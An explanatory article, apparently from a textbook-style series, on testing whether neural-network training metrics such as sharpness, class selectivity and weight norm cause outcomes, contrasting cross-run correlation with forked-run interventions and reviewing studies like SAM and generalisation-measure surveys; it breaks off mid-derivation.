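# Validating training and interpretability metrics by intervention instead of correlation across runs

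## What it means for a metric to drive an outcome

Researchers who train neural networks usually compute other metrics besides the final score, such as sharpness (how steeply the error rises when the network's weights shift a little), class selectivity (how strongly a single neuron prefers one class of image), and policy entropy (how evenly an agent spreads its choices over the possible actions). Many such metrics came into use after someone trained a lot of models, noticed that the metric was lower or higher in the good ones, and began to treat it as a guide to what makes a model good.

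A metric can correlate with good results across a thousand models without affecting those results, because something else about the training changed both. To find out whether the metric drives the results, a researcher has to change it deliberately and see whether the results change too.

### One run, and a fork in it

The vocabulary is easiest to learn from a very small example. In *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, Truong (2026) trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to add two whole numbers from 0 to 96 and give the remainder after division by 97. Each network trained on half of the 9,409 possible pairs and was tested on the other half.

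A run is one training of the network from start to finish, here 30,000 steps. At each step the network receives a batch of 512 sums, and an algorithm called the optimiser adjusts the weights to lower the loss, a measure of error. The seed is the number the computer uses to generate everything random in the run, such as the starting weights and the choice of sums in each batch. Two runs with the same settings but different seeds produce different networks.

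The outcome is whatever the researcher ultimately cares about, in this case the loss on the test sums. A metric is another number proposed as a guide to the outcome. For example, across many runs, networks with a smaller weight norm (the overall size of the network's weights) might do better on the test. That correlation alone wouldn't show whether the smaller norm caused the better results or only accompanied them.

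One way to find out starts from a checkpoint, a saved state of the run from which training can resume. The researcher loads the same checkpoint twice and carries on training twice. This is a fork, and each continuation is a branch. The control branch goes on as before. On the other branch the researcher makes an intervention, a deliberate change meant to move the metric. Truong's intervention was a pulse of weight decay, a setting that shrinks the weights slightly at every step: for 200 steps after the fork point the setting was three times as strong as usual, and then it went back to normal. Both branches used the same random numbers and saw the same batches in the same order, so only the pulse and its consequences could separate them. At a horizon of 500 steps Truong compared the test losses:

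D = log₁₀(test loss with the pulse) − log₁₀(test loss without it)

A value of −1 would mean that the pulse had cut the test loss to a tenth. Truong repeated the fork three times from each checkpoint with fresh random numbers, and the differences between checkpoints were clearly larger than the scatter between repeats. The experiment was designed to test whether two checkpoints that look alike will also respond alike, but the same design could be used to test the weight norm.

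Comparing two separate runs is much less sensitive than comparing two branches of a fork, because separate runs differ in their whole histories. The branches of a fork share everything up to the fork point, which, as *A Physical Response-and-Memory Model for Muon Optimization* (2026) points out, makes the comparison sensitive to which direction of change is better. However, both branches must start from the same full training state. Besides the weights, this state includes the optimiser's running averages of past gradients, the position in the data order, the state of the random-number generator, and sometimes a slowly updated second copy of the network (Sevetlidis and Pavlidis, *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks*, 2026). Restoring only the weights on one branch introduces a second, unintended intervention.

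### Three claims that sound alike

"The weight norm matters for test error" can mean at least three things, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

Saying that a metric drives an outcome may mean only that the metric forecasts it. Correlation is enough for that, provided it has been checked on runs that weren't used to find it. *Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg et al., 2015) illustrates this with two decisions about rain. A policymaker deciding whether to pay for a rain dance needs to know whether dancing causes rain, but someone deciding whether to take an umbrella needs only a forecast. A laboratory that must stop five of its ten half-finished runs also needs only a forecast, so it can use any metric that predicts which runs will turn out worst, whatever the reason it works.

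*What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) gives an example of prediction without causation. It tested ways to predict which problems a base model would learn to solve in a new round of post-training, the further training a language model gets after its initial training on text. The best predictor was a ranking of the problems by how much an existing checkpoint, from another post-training run of the same base model, had improved on them. This ranking beat signals available without such a checkpoint for 8 of 8 held-out runs on one base model and 9 of 10 on another. The forecast requires only that independent runs from one base model tend to improve on the same problems, not that the old checkpoint caused the new run's gains.

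Statistical prediction works well, Pearl (2009) writes in *Causal inference in statistics*, "so long as experimental conditions remain the same". A new optimiser, a new dataset or a decision to optimise the metric itself may break this condition. Even moving from one run to another can change the conditions enough to make predictions fail. Truong computed fifteen descriptors of each checkpoint, and within a run they predicted how the response to the pulse would differ from that run's average. Truong then used the descriptors to match checkpoints from independent runs that would respond alike. They seemed to improve on loss and weight norm by 16.1%, but 30% of placebo versions, in which the descriptors' extra information was shuffled between runs, did as well or better.

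The causal claim is that changing the metric changes the outcome. Correlation cannot settle this. Testing it requires an intervention, a manipulation check (a measurement confirming that the metric moved), and some reason to believe that the intervention had no off-target effect, meaning an effect on the outcome that didn't come through the metric. People tend to skip the last requirement. In *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks*, Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2023) looked at the many remedies for plasticity loss, the tendency of a network to become worse at learning new things as training goes on. Some remedies reset layers, while others reset individual neurons or penalise certain features. All of them help, but Lyle and colleagues thought it unlikely that they all work by the same mechanism. So when a remedy built around some metric improves the outcome, this is evidence that the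 remedy works, but only weak evidence that the metric drives the outcome.

A third claim is that the metric predicts what some *other* change will do, such as whether a batch four times as large will hurt the test score. Testing this claim requires varying only the batch size and checking whether the metric and the outcome change together. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, ran this kind of test on more than 10,000 image classifiers and over 40 metrics. For each training setting, they took small groups of models that differed only in that setting, scored how well the metric's ranking of each group agreed with the ranking by generalisation gap (the difference between test error and training error), and averaged the scores over all the groups. A metric with a high score for batch size is good at predicting how batch size affects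 the generalisation gap.

If changing the batch size changes both a metric and the final result, that is experimental evidence about the batch size, not about the metric. Jiang and colleagues warn that the setting could cause both changes while the metric has no effect. A metric can therefore be a good guide to batch size without driving the outcome. The gradient noise scale, which measures how much gradients vary from example to example, is useful for this whether or not it drives the final result. Conversely, a smaller weight norm might improve the test score, yet the norm could still be a poor predictor of a larger batch's effect, because batch size also affects the score in ways the norm doesn't reflect.

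### Observing a metric and setting it

Standard notation distinguishes the forecast from the causal claim. Here, M is the metric and Y is the outcome.

E[Y | M = m] is the average outcome among those runs in which the metric happened to come out at m.

E[Y | do(M = m)] is the average outcome we would get if we set the metric to m in every run and left the rest of the process alone.

The "do" notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, whose framework gives each variable an equation that describes how its causes produce it. To work out the effect of do(M = m), one replaces the equation for M with M = m and keeps all the other equations. The effect of moving the metric from m to m′ is then E[Y | do(M = m′)] − E[Y | do(M = m)].

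*Testing Identifiability of Causal Effects* (Galles and Pearl, 2013) uses a garden sprinkler to explain the difference between observing a variable and setting it. Someone who sees that the sprinkler is on can infer that the season is dry and that it probably has not rained, but someone who turns it on can infer neither. Similarly, a small weight norm in a training run is a hint about the run's learning rate, its weight decay and perhaps a lucky seed, any of which may have helped the test score directly. If a researcher has forced the norm down, its small value no longer gives any hint about these factors.

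How far apart can the two quantities be? *A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (2026) works through the extreme case, a pure confounder: one hidden cause U acts on both X and Y, and X has no effect on Y at all. There

Pr(Y = 1 | X = 1) = 1, but Pr(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = p,

where p is the ordinary rate at which Y = 1 occurs. In terms of training, imagine that 30% of runs use a good learning rate, and that a good learning rate always produces both a small norm and a good test score, while the other runs get neither. Every run with a small norm succeeds, so the correlation is perfect. Now force the norm to be small in all runs. Still 30% succeed. A strong correlation is thus no guarantee of even a weak effect, and *From Dependence to Causation* (2016) notes that in principle the difference between observing and intervening can be arbitrarily large, even when the intervention is tiny.

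Pearl shows that the two quantities must agree when the metric acts on the outcome and the remaining influences on the outcome are independent of the metric. That independence is unlikely in neural network training, since the learning rate, the data and the seed can all affect both the metric and the outcome.

### Why no dial sets a metric

do(M = m) looks as easy to carry out as it is to write. For a learning rate it is: the researcher types in a number. A metric has no such entry in the settings file.

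König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, give a useful way to see this. They call everything that the researcher controls the recipe, written ψ: the architecture, the training data, the seeds and so on. The model and all measurements on it follow from the recipe, apart from some leftover randomness. The effect of a change a to the recipe is

τ(a, y; ψ) = E[y(a) | ψ] − E[y(∅) | ψ],

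the average outcome with the change minus the average outcome without it. The metric appears nowhere in ψ. It comes out at the far end of training along with the outcome, and a researcher can reach it only by changing something else, which will usually have other consequences as well.

Epidemiologists have argued over the same difficulty with body mass index. Nobody can set a person's index directly, only change it through things like diet or exercise. Pearl (2018), in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, reports Miguel Hernán and Sarah Taubman's argument that "the effect of obesity" is not well defined, because different ways of changing the index may lead to different mortality even at the same final index. Pearl disagrees, arguing that do(obesity = x) refers to an ideal, minimal intervention that changes obesity and nothing else, and that it makes sense even if nobody can perform it. He compares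 obesity to the gas pressure in a tyre, which a person can change only through volume, temperature or the amount of gas, but which plainly affects how bumpy the ride is.

Both sides have a point about metrics in machine learning. Pearl is right that the question is meaningful, but an experiment first measures the effect of the diet, and a further argument is needed to attribute that effect to the index. That argument is harder to make for some metrics than for others. Tyre pressure acts on the wall of the tyre in the same way however it was produced. But a weight norm summarises perhaps millions of weights in one number, and two networks with the same norm may have little else in common.

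The closest thing to a dial is to write the metric into the loss. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, did this for class selectivity. Their index for a neuron is

SI = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest + ε),

where μ_max is the neuron's average activity for its favourite class, μ_rest its average activity for all the other classes, and ε a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The index is 0 for a neuron that responds equally to everything and 1 for a neuron that responds to a single class. Leavitt and Morcos averaged it over the network, multiplied the average by a factor α and subtracted the product from the loss. A positive α rewards selectivity during training and a negative α penalises it. Before drawing any conclusions they checked that selectivity really did fall as α became more negative.

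The researcher sets α, but the optimiser determines the resulting selectivity. Jiang and colleagues describe two ways this method can fail. First, the extra term can make the loss harder to minimise, so the metric never moves as intended and the experiment can't show whether it affects the outcome. Second, the optimiser may already be pushing the metric in the same direction, so the penalty adds little. The outcome then stays the same, even though the metric may have a large effect on it.

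### Changing the training, or changing the trained model

A researcher can also intervene after training is over. The usual method is ablation, in which the researcher sets a neuron's output to zero and measures how much worse the model performs. This tests whether the trained model relies on the neuron, but not whether the network had to develop such neurons in order to learn, a difference Leavitt and Morcos stress. The neuron was present throughout training, so ablation can't show how the network would have learned without it. And if several neurons do the same job, removing any one of them will barely affect performance, even if the model relies on them as a group.

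Interventions during training have the opposite weakness, because a network trained with a penalty on some property has thousands of steps in which to learn another solution. If it ends up just as accurate, then networks can reach that accuracy without the property, but an ordinary network that has the property may still depend on it.

Ablating neurons in a trained network and intervening during training can lead to different conclusions about the same neurons. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues, 2023) studied ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, on the ImageNet collection of photographs. In the trained network, ablating class-selective neurons did less damage than ablating random neurons, except in the last block of layers, where a preference for particular classes is part of classifying images. That result alone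 would suggest that selectivity in the earlier layers is a by-product. But penalising selectivity from the start of training made the final network significantly worse. When the penalty began only at epoch 5 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), accuracy was not substantially different from normal.

Ablation at different points in training partly showed this, since removing selective neurons hurt performance more in the first epochs than later. But removing random neurons hurt even more at every epoch, so ablation alone would hardly have suggested that early training depended on the selective ones. We therefore need to intervene on training, at the right time, to test a claim about how networks come to learn something, and on a particular model to test a claim about what that model is doing.

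## Why correlation across runs misleads, with sharpness as the example

Imagine a laboratory that trains several hundred networks which differ mainly in their learning rate, the size of the step the optimiser takes at each update. Write L for the learning rate, scaled so that it has mean 0 and variance 1 across the runs. In this laboratory a higher learning rate raises some metric M, and it also raises the test score Y:

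M = L + e

Y = L + u

Here e and u stand for everything else that affects the metric M and the score Y, such as the seed. They are independent of L and of each other, and each has variance 0.25. M does not appear in the equation for Y, so the metric has no effect on the score.

The metric and the score still correlate strongly. They share only L, so their covariance equals the variance of L, which is 1. Each has variance 1 + 0.25 = 1.25, so their correlation is 1/1.25 = 0.8. On average, a run whose metric is one unit higher scores 0.8 units higher. But do(M = m) replaces only the first equation, so the scores stay the same.

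The correlation can even have the wrong sign. Suppose the metric does harm:

Y = L − 0.5M + u

Substituting for M gives Y = 0.5L − 0.5e + u. The covariance of M and Y is now 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.375 and the variance of Y is 0.5625, so the correlation is 0.375/√(1.25 × 0.5625), or about +0.45. Runs with a higher M still have a higher Y on average, but raising M by one unit lowers Y by half a unit. A researcher who trusted the correlation and rewarded M during training would get worse models.

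Comparing only runs with the same learning rate removes the correlation in the first example, and in the second it changes the slope of Y against M to −0.5, the true effect. This works because L is the only confounder and the laboratory recorded it. If an unlogged factor influenced both e and u and gave them a covariance of 0.2, M and Y in the first example would correlate at 0.2/0.25 = 0.8 even among runs with the same learning rate, though M would still have no effect on Y. König and colleagues point out that it is impossible to tell from observational data alone whether such a confounder remains.

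Choosing the learning rates at random wouldn't help. As with batch size earlier, that is an experiment on the setting, not on the metric. It measures

total effect of L on Y = direct effect of L + (effect of L on M) × (effect of M on Y).

In the second example, this becomes 0.5 = 1 + 1 × (−0.5). The laboratory sees M rise by 1 and Y rise by 0.5. It would see the same changes if the learning rate had no direct effect and the metric had an effect of +0.5. Training ten times as many networks would narrow the error bars but would not help determine which explanation is correct.

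### Correlations from time, pooling and missing runs

Within a single run, time can be a confounder, as the learning rate was above. Any two quantities that rise steadily during training will correlate, such as the gap between training and test accuracy and the size of the log file.

Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Why Does Train–Validation Separation Emerge?*, which examines why training accuracy keeps rising during fine-tuning after held-out accuracy has levelled off. For each of a fixed set of training examples, they computed how strongly the loss depends on each of a chosen set of weights, ignored the signs, and scaled the resulting profile to add up to 1. Their metric is the spread of these profiles around their average, so it is high when different examples depend on different weights. They tracked it through 90 fine-tuning runs, covering three language models and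 six tasks, and correlated it within each run with the gap between training and held-out accuracy. As controls, they repeated the correlation after removing a fitted time trend from both series, and again using the changes from one epoch to the next.

| Control for time | Mean correlation | Runs with a positive correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.841 | 90 of 90 |
| Linear trend removed | 0.772 | 89 of 90 |
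| Quadratic trend removed | 0.468 | 82 of 90 |
| Logarithmic trend removed | 0.435 | 79 of 90 |
| One-epoch changes | 0.587 | 85 of 90 |

Removing a linear trend barely lowers the correlation, but removing a curved one roughly halves it. This makes sense because many quantities change quickly early in training and then flatten out. For Qwen3-1.7B, one of the three models, removing a logarithmic trend lowered the correlation from 0.770 to 0.308. The remaining correlation is good evidence that the metric and the gap share more than a general drift. It doesn't establish that one affects the other, because a common cause can also fluctuate from epoch to epoch. Detrending can also discard part of a real effect if the metric drives the gap smoothly. Li and colleagues also ran an intervention on forked branches, which doesn't depend on the choice of curve.

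Pooling runs from different groups can also mislead. Johnson and Zhang (2023), in *Inconsistency, Instability, and Generalization Gap of Deep Neural Network Training*, measured how much a network's predictions change when it is retrained with new random numbers or new training data. With constant learning rates, this metric predicted the generalisation gap only among runs that shared a learning rate. At the same gap, runs with a larger rate had a larger value of the metric, so a comparison across rates could easily rank two runs wrongly. Pooling can also create a correlation if one family of models has both a higher metric and higher scores than another, even if there is none within either family. König and colleagues warn that where the metric's effect differs between families, a pooled analysis averages over the differences, and the average may describe none of the families.

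Leaving out failed runs can create a correlation that the full set of runs doesn't have. Suppose half of a laboratory's runs have a high value of some metric and half a low one, and half of each group use heavy data augmentation (random cropping, recolouring and similar changes to the training images). Augmentation improves the test score, and nothing else affects it. Now suppose runs with both a high metric and heavy augmentation never reach the target training loss, so the laboratory discards them. Among the remaining runs, half of those with a low metric use heavy augmentation, and none of those with a high metric do. A low metric now predicts a better score, even though the metric doesn't affect the score. Jiang and colleagues discarded every network that failed to reach their target loss. That was less than 5% of them, so it probably did little harm, but a study of less stable training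 could lose many more.

Release date also confounds comparisons of public models. Newer model families need much less computing power to reach a given benchmark score, but this may not be due to their architectures. König and colleagues note that over the same years, developers have increasingly tuned their training data to resemble the benchmarks. Any property of models that has drifted over those years will correlate with the scores. Adjusting for the training data would help, but developers often keep it secret. König and colleagues describe a workaround in which researchers fine-tuned all the models in their sample on data relevant to the test. This makes the models more comparable, but the comparison then measures how well each model adapts to the task.

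### What sharpness measures

Sharpness is the best-studied metric that rests on correlation. Training ends near a minimum of the loss, where small changes to the weights no longer improve it. The minimum is flat if the loss stays low for some distance around it, and sharp if the loss climbs steeply. Flat minima are intuitively preferable because new data shift the loss surface slightly, and a slight shift raises the loss very little at a flat minimum. The idea goes back at least to Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber in the 1990s. It became popular in 2016, when Nitish Keskar and colleagues found that networks trained with large batches did worse on test data and ended in sharper minima.

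Researchers use several definitions. One is the largest rise in the loss within a distance ρ of the weights w:

S(w) = max L(w + δ) − L(w), over all changes δ of length at most ρ.

L is the training loss. Another definition averages over random changes instead of taking the worst one. For small ρ near a minimum, both depend on the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the loss. The worst case is about ½ρ² times the Hessian's largest eigenvalue (the curvature in the steepest direction), and the average is about ½ρ² times its trace (the sum of the curvatures in all directions).

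*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) showed that such definitions have a serious defect. Many networks use rectified linear units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Multiplying the input of such a unit by 10 multiplies its output by 10, so one can multiply all the weights of one layer by 10 and divide those of the next layer by 10 without changing the function the network computes.

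Rescaling a network's weights can change its sharpness without changing its outputs. For example, a network that outputs w₂ × max(0, w₁x), trained on a single example with input 1 and target 1, has squared error (w₁w₂ − 1)² when both weights are positive. Every positive pair with w₁w₂ = 1 is therefore a minimum, and the trace of the Hessian there is 2(w₁² + w₂²). The trace is 4 at w₁ = w₂ = 1 and about 200 at w₁ = 10, w₂ = 0.1, so the second network is about fifty times as sharp even though both compute the same function. Dinh and colleagues proved that in networks of this kind, rescaling can make the Hessian's largest eigenvalue arbitrarily large, starting from any minimum where the Hessian isn't zero. A third definition of sharpness, based on the volume of the region in which the loss stays low, also fails because rescaling makes that volume infinite for every minimum.

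Rescaling is an intervention on the trained network that can change the metric by an arbitrarily large amount without changing the outcome. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) makes a similar point about weight norm, which can grow in a linear classifier without changing any of its decisions. This doesn't rule out sharpness as an explanation, because ordinary training may rarely produce such lopsided networks, and a better definition can remove the sensitivity to rescaling. Adaptive sharpness, for example, changes each weight in proportion to its size. In the two-weight example, this replaces the trace with 2w₂²w₁² + 2w₁²w₂², which is 4 at both minima.

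### The large correlation studies

Sharpness did well in the study by Jiang and colleagues, whose method of comparing networks that differ in a single setting was described earlier. For the main analysis, they chose seven settings, gave each three values, and trained all 2,187 combinations on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. They stopped each network at the same training loss because differences in loss would otherwise have helped to predict the generalisation gap. Their most successful version of sharpness measures how far the weights can be moved in the worst direction, in proportion to their sizes, before the training error exceeds 10%. A shorter distance means a sharper minimum.

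They scored each metric by Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if the metric orders the networks exactly as the generalisation gap does, −1 if it reverses the order, and 0 if the two are unrelated. This version of sharpness averaged 0.516 over the seven settings. The number of parameters averaged −0.154, and a well-known theoretical bound based on the norms of the layers averaged −0.434.

Jiang and colleagues also ranked the networks by the setting itself, in the direction people believe improves generalisation, for instance with larger learning rates first.

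| Setting that differs | Rank correlation of sharpness with the gap | Rank correlation of the setting itself with the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.762 | 0.733 |
| Weight decay | 0.741 | 0.735 |
| Depth | 0.824 | 0.909 |
| Batch size | 0.570 | 0.652 |
| Width | 0.269 | 0.171 |
| Optimiser | 0.297 | −0.055 |
| Dropout | 0.148 | 0.969 |

Sharpness predicts the gap well for learning rate, weight decay, depth and batch size, but only about as well as the setting itself does. We would expect these numbers whether sharpness caused the gap or only reflected the setting, as M reflects L in the made-up laboratory. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, has a large and consistent effect on the gap, but sharpness reflects almost none of it.

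To get closer to causation, Jiang and colleagues used a form of conditional correlation. They took pairs of networks and measured how much information the sign of the difference in the metric gives about the sign of the difference in the gap, given the values of certain settings in both networks. They repeated this for every choice of up to two settings and kept the lowest result. On a scale from 0 to 1, sharpness scored 0.054, a random metric scored at most 0.0004, and the true gap blurred by random noise of about five percentage points scored 0.050. So sharpness carries information about the gap that no two settings can account for.

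This improves on a raw correlation but only partly solves the problem. Holding two settings fixed leaves five that can still confound the comparison. Jiang and colleagues could not hold all seven fixed, because the calculation would then have no variation left to use. The method also assumes that a setting affects the gap only through some measurable property of the network. If nobody has thought of that property, and sharpness closely tracks it, sharpness will pass the test. Jiang and colleagues call their averaged score only a "small step" towards capturing causal relationships.

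Dziugaite and colleagues objected to the averaging because a metric can have a good average even if it gets the effect of a few changes exactly backwards, and those failures are the informative part. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of house numbers, varying learning rate, width, depth and the amount of training data. They compared pairs of settings that differed in one respect, such as two layers against three, using ten seeds for each setting. For each change, they recorded how often a metric wrongly predicted which network would have the larger generalization gap, and they judged the metric by its worst result.

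Dziugaite and colleagues evaluated 24 measures in this way, on more than 1.6 million pairs of experiments. Each measure failed completely under at least one change, predicting the wrong direction for every combination of seeds. One flatness measure did well when the depth went from three layers to four but failed completely when it went from four to five. Some of the norm-based bounds grew when the networks got more training data, although more data generally shrinks the generalization gap. They also found that noise could be mistaken for a real effect. Only 328 of 4,000 changes in width altered the gap by enough to be worth predicting.

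The criterion may be too strict for a causal question. Adding a layer may reduce sharpness and also harm the network in some other way. If that harm outweighs the benefit of lower sharpness, sharpness will predict the wrong direction of change even though it has a real effect. A complete failure under one change therefore rules out sharpness as a universal predictor, but not as a cause. Dziugaite and colleagues expect useful theories to have a limited scope, and some measures did predict well across most of the changes. They varied only settings and data, and they suggest intervening on the course of training itself as future work.

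### Sharpness as a reading of the learning rate

By 2023, adaptive sharpness had dealt with the rescaling problem, and much larger networks were available. In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023), Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues tested whether the correlation still held. Among 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, with test errors from 21.8% to 37.2%, the correlation between sharpness and test error was close to zero or negative.

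They then returned to CIFAR-10, where sharpness had done well, and trained 200 convolutional networks and 200 transformers, keeping only those with a training error of at most 1%. Among the convolutional networks, sharpness correlated strongly with test error only within subgroups that shared the same augmentation and the same setting for mixup, which trains on blends of two images. The correlation did not hold across subgroups, and the pooled value was 0.30 in one case and −0.36 in another. The transformers showed no strong positive correlation even within subgroups, and many networks with the same test error differed tenfold in sharpness.

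The correlation within subgroups is suspect because the learning rate still varied within them. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that higher learning rates correlated with lower sharpness, most clearly within those subgroups. Higher learning rates often help convolutional networks trained from scratch, so flatter networks will look better whether or not flatness has any effect.

Fine-tuning helps separate the effect of sharpness from that of the learning rate, because a high learning rate can do damage there. Andriushchenko and colleagues examined 72 versions of CLIP, a model pretrained on a very large collection of images. Other researchers had fine-tuned most of these versions on ImageNet with different settings. On unusual images, such as sketches, the *sharper* models consistently did better. Their explanation is that small learning rates preserve more of what the model learned in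 pretraining, which makes it more robust on unfamiliar images. In both situations, smaller learning rates went with sharper models, and the relation between sharpness and test error changed sign when the learning rate's effect did.

Andriushchenko and colleagues also measured sharpness in 50 of the 100 copies of the language model BERT that other researchers had fine-tuned on one task, changing only the seed. The 100 copies did about equally well on ordinary test questions, but their accuracy on one set of deliberately tricky questions ranged from 5% to 55%. Among the 50 measured, no correlation between sharpness and error exceeded 0.04. With no differences in settings to reflect, sharpness was no use for telling good copies from bad ones.

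Defenders of sharpness can reply that all this discredits a particular formula and that a better one may exist. The work of Andriushchenko and colleagues offers some support for this. In a very simple model they could derive which version of sharpness ought to predict the error, and the answer depended on the data: one version suits problems in which few inputs matter, and another suits problems in which many do. Zhang, Sun and Liu (2025), in *Rényi Sharpness*, proposed a new formula. They argue that what matters is how unevenly the curvature is distributed over the directions, and not how large it is. They divide each eigenvalue λᵢ of the Hessian by the sum of all of them, which gives shares pᵢ, and define sharpness as

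−H_α = −(1/(1 − α)) log Σ pᵢ^α.

H_α is the Rényi entropy, a measure of evenness, and α sets how much weight the largest eigenvalues get. Multiplying all of a layer's eigenvalues by the same factor leaves their shares unchanged, so the rescaling of Dinh and colleagues has no effect on the metric computed layer by layer. Zhang and colleagues report that it correlates strongly with the generalisation gap for several image classifiers, more strongly than the older measures do.

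This doesn't adequately answer the causal objection. Zhang and colleagues varied the learning rate, the optimiser and the weight decay to obtain networks with different gaps, so the same confounders remain. They also tried several values of α and plotted the one with the highest correlation, which favours the new metric, although they searched over a parameter of two rival measures as well. The choice of α isn't arbitrary, since their rule for predicting from the spectrum of the Hessian whether it should lie above or below 1 agreed with the best-fitting value in 1,451 of 1,630 cases. But the correlation across the same kind of runs could be tighter because the new metric reflects the training settings more accurately.

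### Training for flatness

*Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (2020) also provides evidence from intervention. It introduced SAM, a training method that reduces the loss and its sharpness together. At each step, SAM moves the weights a short way in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. This favours weights whose whole neighbourhood has a low loss.

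In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, SAM raised the accuracy of a 56-layer network on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, from 72.60% to 74.86%, and that of a larger network from 81.47% to 83.55%. Johnson and Zhang confirmed that it lowers both sharpness and the generalisation gap. This is much stronger evidence than the correlation studies could offer, because a deliberate change moved the metric and was followed by a better outcome.

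It still leaves open whether the outcome improved *because* sharpness fell. SAM replaces the gradient at every training step, which could help the network in ways unrelated to sharpness (an off-target effect). Johnson and Zhang also tried a method that trains two networks side by side and penalises them for making different predictions. In several of their ten combinations of data, network and training method, the gap shrank while sharpness stayed relatively high, and in some the gap shrank further than with SAM. Low sharpness is therefore not necessary for shrinking the gap, though it may still be how SAM shrinks it.

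To examine SAM's approach of minimizing sharpness, Wen, Li and Ma (2023) asked in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization* whether the flattest networks that fit the training data also get new inputs right. They used two-layer networks, small enough for proofs, and measured sharpness by the trace of the Hessian. The networks trained on 100 examples. Each input was a list of 30 numbers, each 1 or −1, and the correct answer was the product of the first two.

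In networks without bias terms (constants added to each neuron's input), every flattest solution generalises given enough training data, and SAM found one that generalised perfectly. The usual claim that flatness leads to generalisation holds in this case.

Adding bias terms changes the answer. Wen and colleagues constructed a network with a separate neuron for each training example, which responds only to that example. The network answers every training question correctly but outputs zero for all other inputs, so it has learned nothing about the rule. They proved that no solution is flatter. Another solution, with just four active neurons, is equally flat and gets every input right, so sharpness can't distinguish between them. In this network, using SAM to reduce sharpness brought it much lower than ordinary gradient descent with weight decay did, but generalisation was much worse.

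The third case is the hardest to reconcile with the usual explanation. Wen and colleagues replaced the plain hidden layer with one that rescales its activity to a fixed length, a simplified form of a common component called layer normalisation. As in the case with bias terms, a network that memorises and a network that has learned the rule are both as flat as possible. This time, however, SAM found a network that generalised almost perfectly. Since both kinds of network are equally flat, something other than low sharpness must have led SAM to the one that generalises, and Wen and colleagues do not know what.

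Wen and colleagues' results show that SAM can lower sharpness without improving generalisation, and that when generalisation does improve, low sharpness may not be the only cause. But they used tiny networks on an artificial problem, and they caution that they cover only a few architectures, so the results don't show that flatness is irrelevant when SAM improves a large image classifier.

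## Choosing an intervention that moves the metric and little else

Every method of moving a metric, including SAM, also changes other things about training. A researcher can choose a method with few side effects, measure those effects, and add control branches that share them.

Several examples below concern grokking, in which a network fits its training examples early but starts to get test examples right only thousands of steps later. Small networks do this reliably on addition with remainders, the task from the first example of a fork. The outcome in these examples is how long the network takes to generalise, and researchers have attributed the delay to several metrics.

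### Ways to move a metric

The most direct way to move a metric is to add it to the loss, as Leavitt and Morcos did with class selectivity. However, the extra term's gradients also change other properties of the network. Howe (2026), in *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay*, tested whether networks grok late because they need time to form internal representations that suit the task. Howe's extra term pulled together the representations of all number pairs with the same answer. It also raised the weight norm from about 50 to between 105 and 150, and a high norm can delay grokking by itself.

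A researcher can instead set the activations directly, by holding a neuron at a constant value, adding noise to a layer or blending the activations of different examples. This takes effect immediately. But a neuron held constant passes no gradient back, so the earlier layers learn differently. The later layers also receive inputs that an unmodified network might never produce. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) documents interventions on language model activations that succeeded through the wrong mechanism.

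Projection acts on the weights after the optimiser has computed its update, and can remove the part of the update that would move the metric. For the weight norm, it can rescale all the weights after each step to hold the norm at a chosen value, which controls the metric about as directly as any method can. However, Truong (2026) points out in *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?* that scaling up the weights also scales up the logits, the raw scores the network gives to the possible answers. Larger logits push the network's probabilities towards 0 and 1, which can slow learning.

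Changing the training data leaves the network and the optimiser alone, but it rarely alters only one property of the data. *Learned, Then Lost* (Speck and Shepard, 2026) discusses an earlier experiment in which networks saw blurred images early in training. Blurring changes both the content of the images and their difficulty, so the experiment couldn't show which mattered. Speck and Shepard changed much less. They trained small language models from scratch and, at step 200 of 9,536, replaced one of the 256 rows of text in a single batch with a row containing a passage about either a real person or an invented one. The two passages had the same length, and their effects on the batch's gradient differed in size by only 0.14%. But the passage about the real person was also true, so the comparison can't separate the effect of familiarity from that of truth.

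Changing the architecture usually moves many metrics at once. Lyle and colleagues found that normalisation layers were among the best remedies for plasticity loss, but adding one changes the whole loss surface. An architectural change can also alter what a metric means. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) found that holding the norm high delays grokking. It also found that layer normalisation uncouples the norm from the function the network computes, so a norm of 50 means different things in networks with and without layer normalisation. Forking is also awkward, because inserting a layer into a checkpoint usually changes its outputs immediately.

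Rescalings that leave the function unchanged, like those Dinh and colleagues used to inflate sharpness, look like the ideal intervention. If the researcher measures the test error straight away, though, it can't change, whatever role sharpness plays during training. If training continues, the rescaling has a side effect. Take the two-weight network from before, with output w₁w₂ and error (w₁w₂ − 1)², at a point slightly away from a minimum. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes the output by about

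−2η(w₁² + w₂²)(w₁w₂ − 1).

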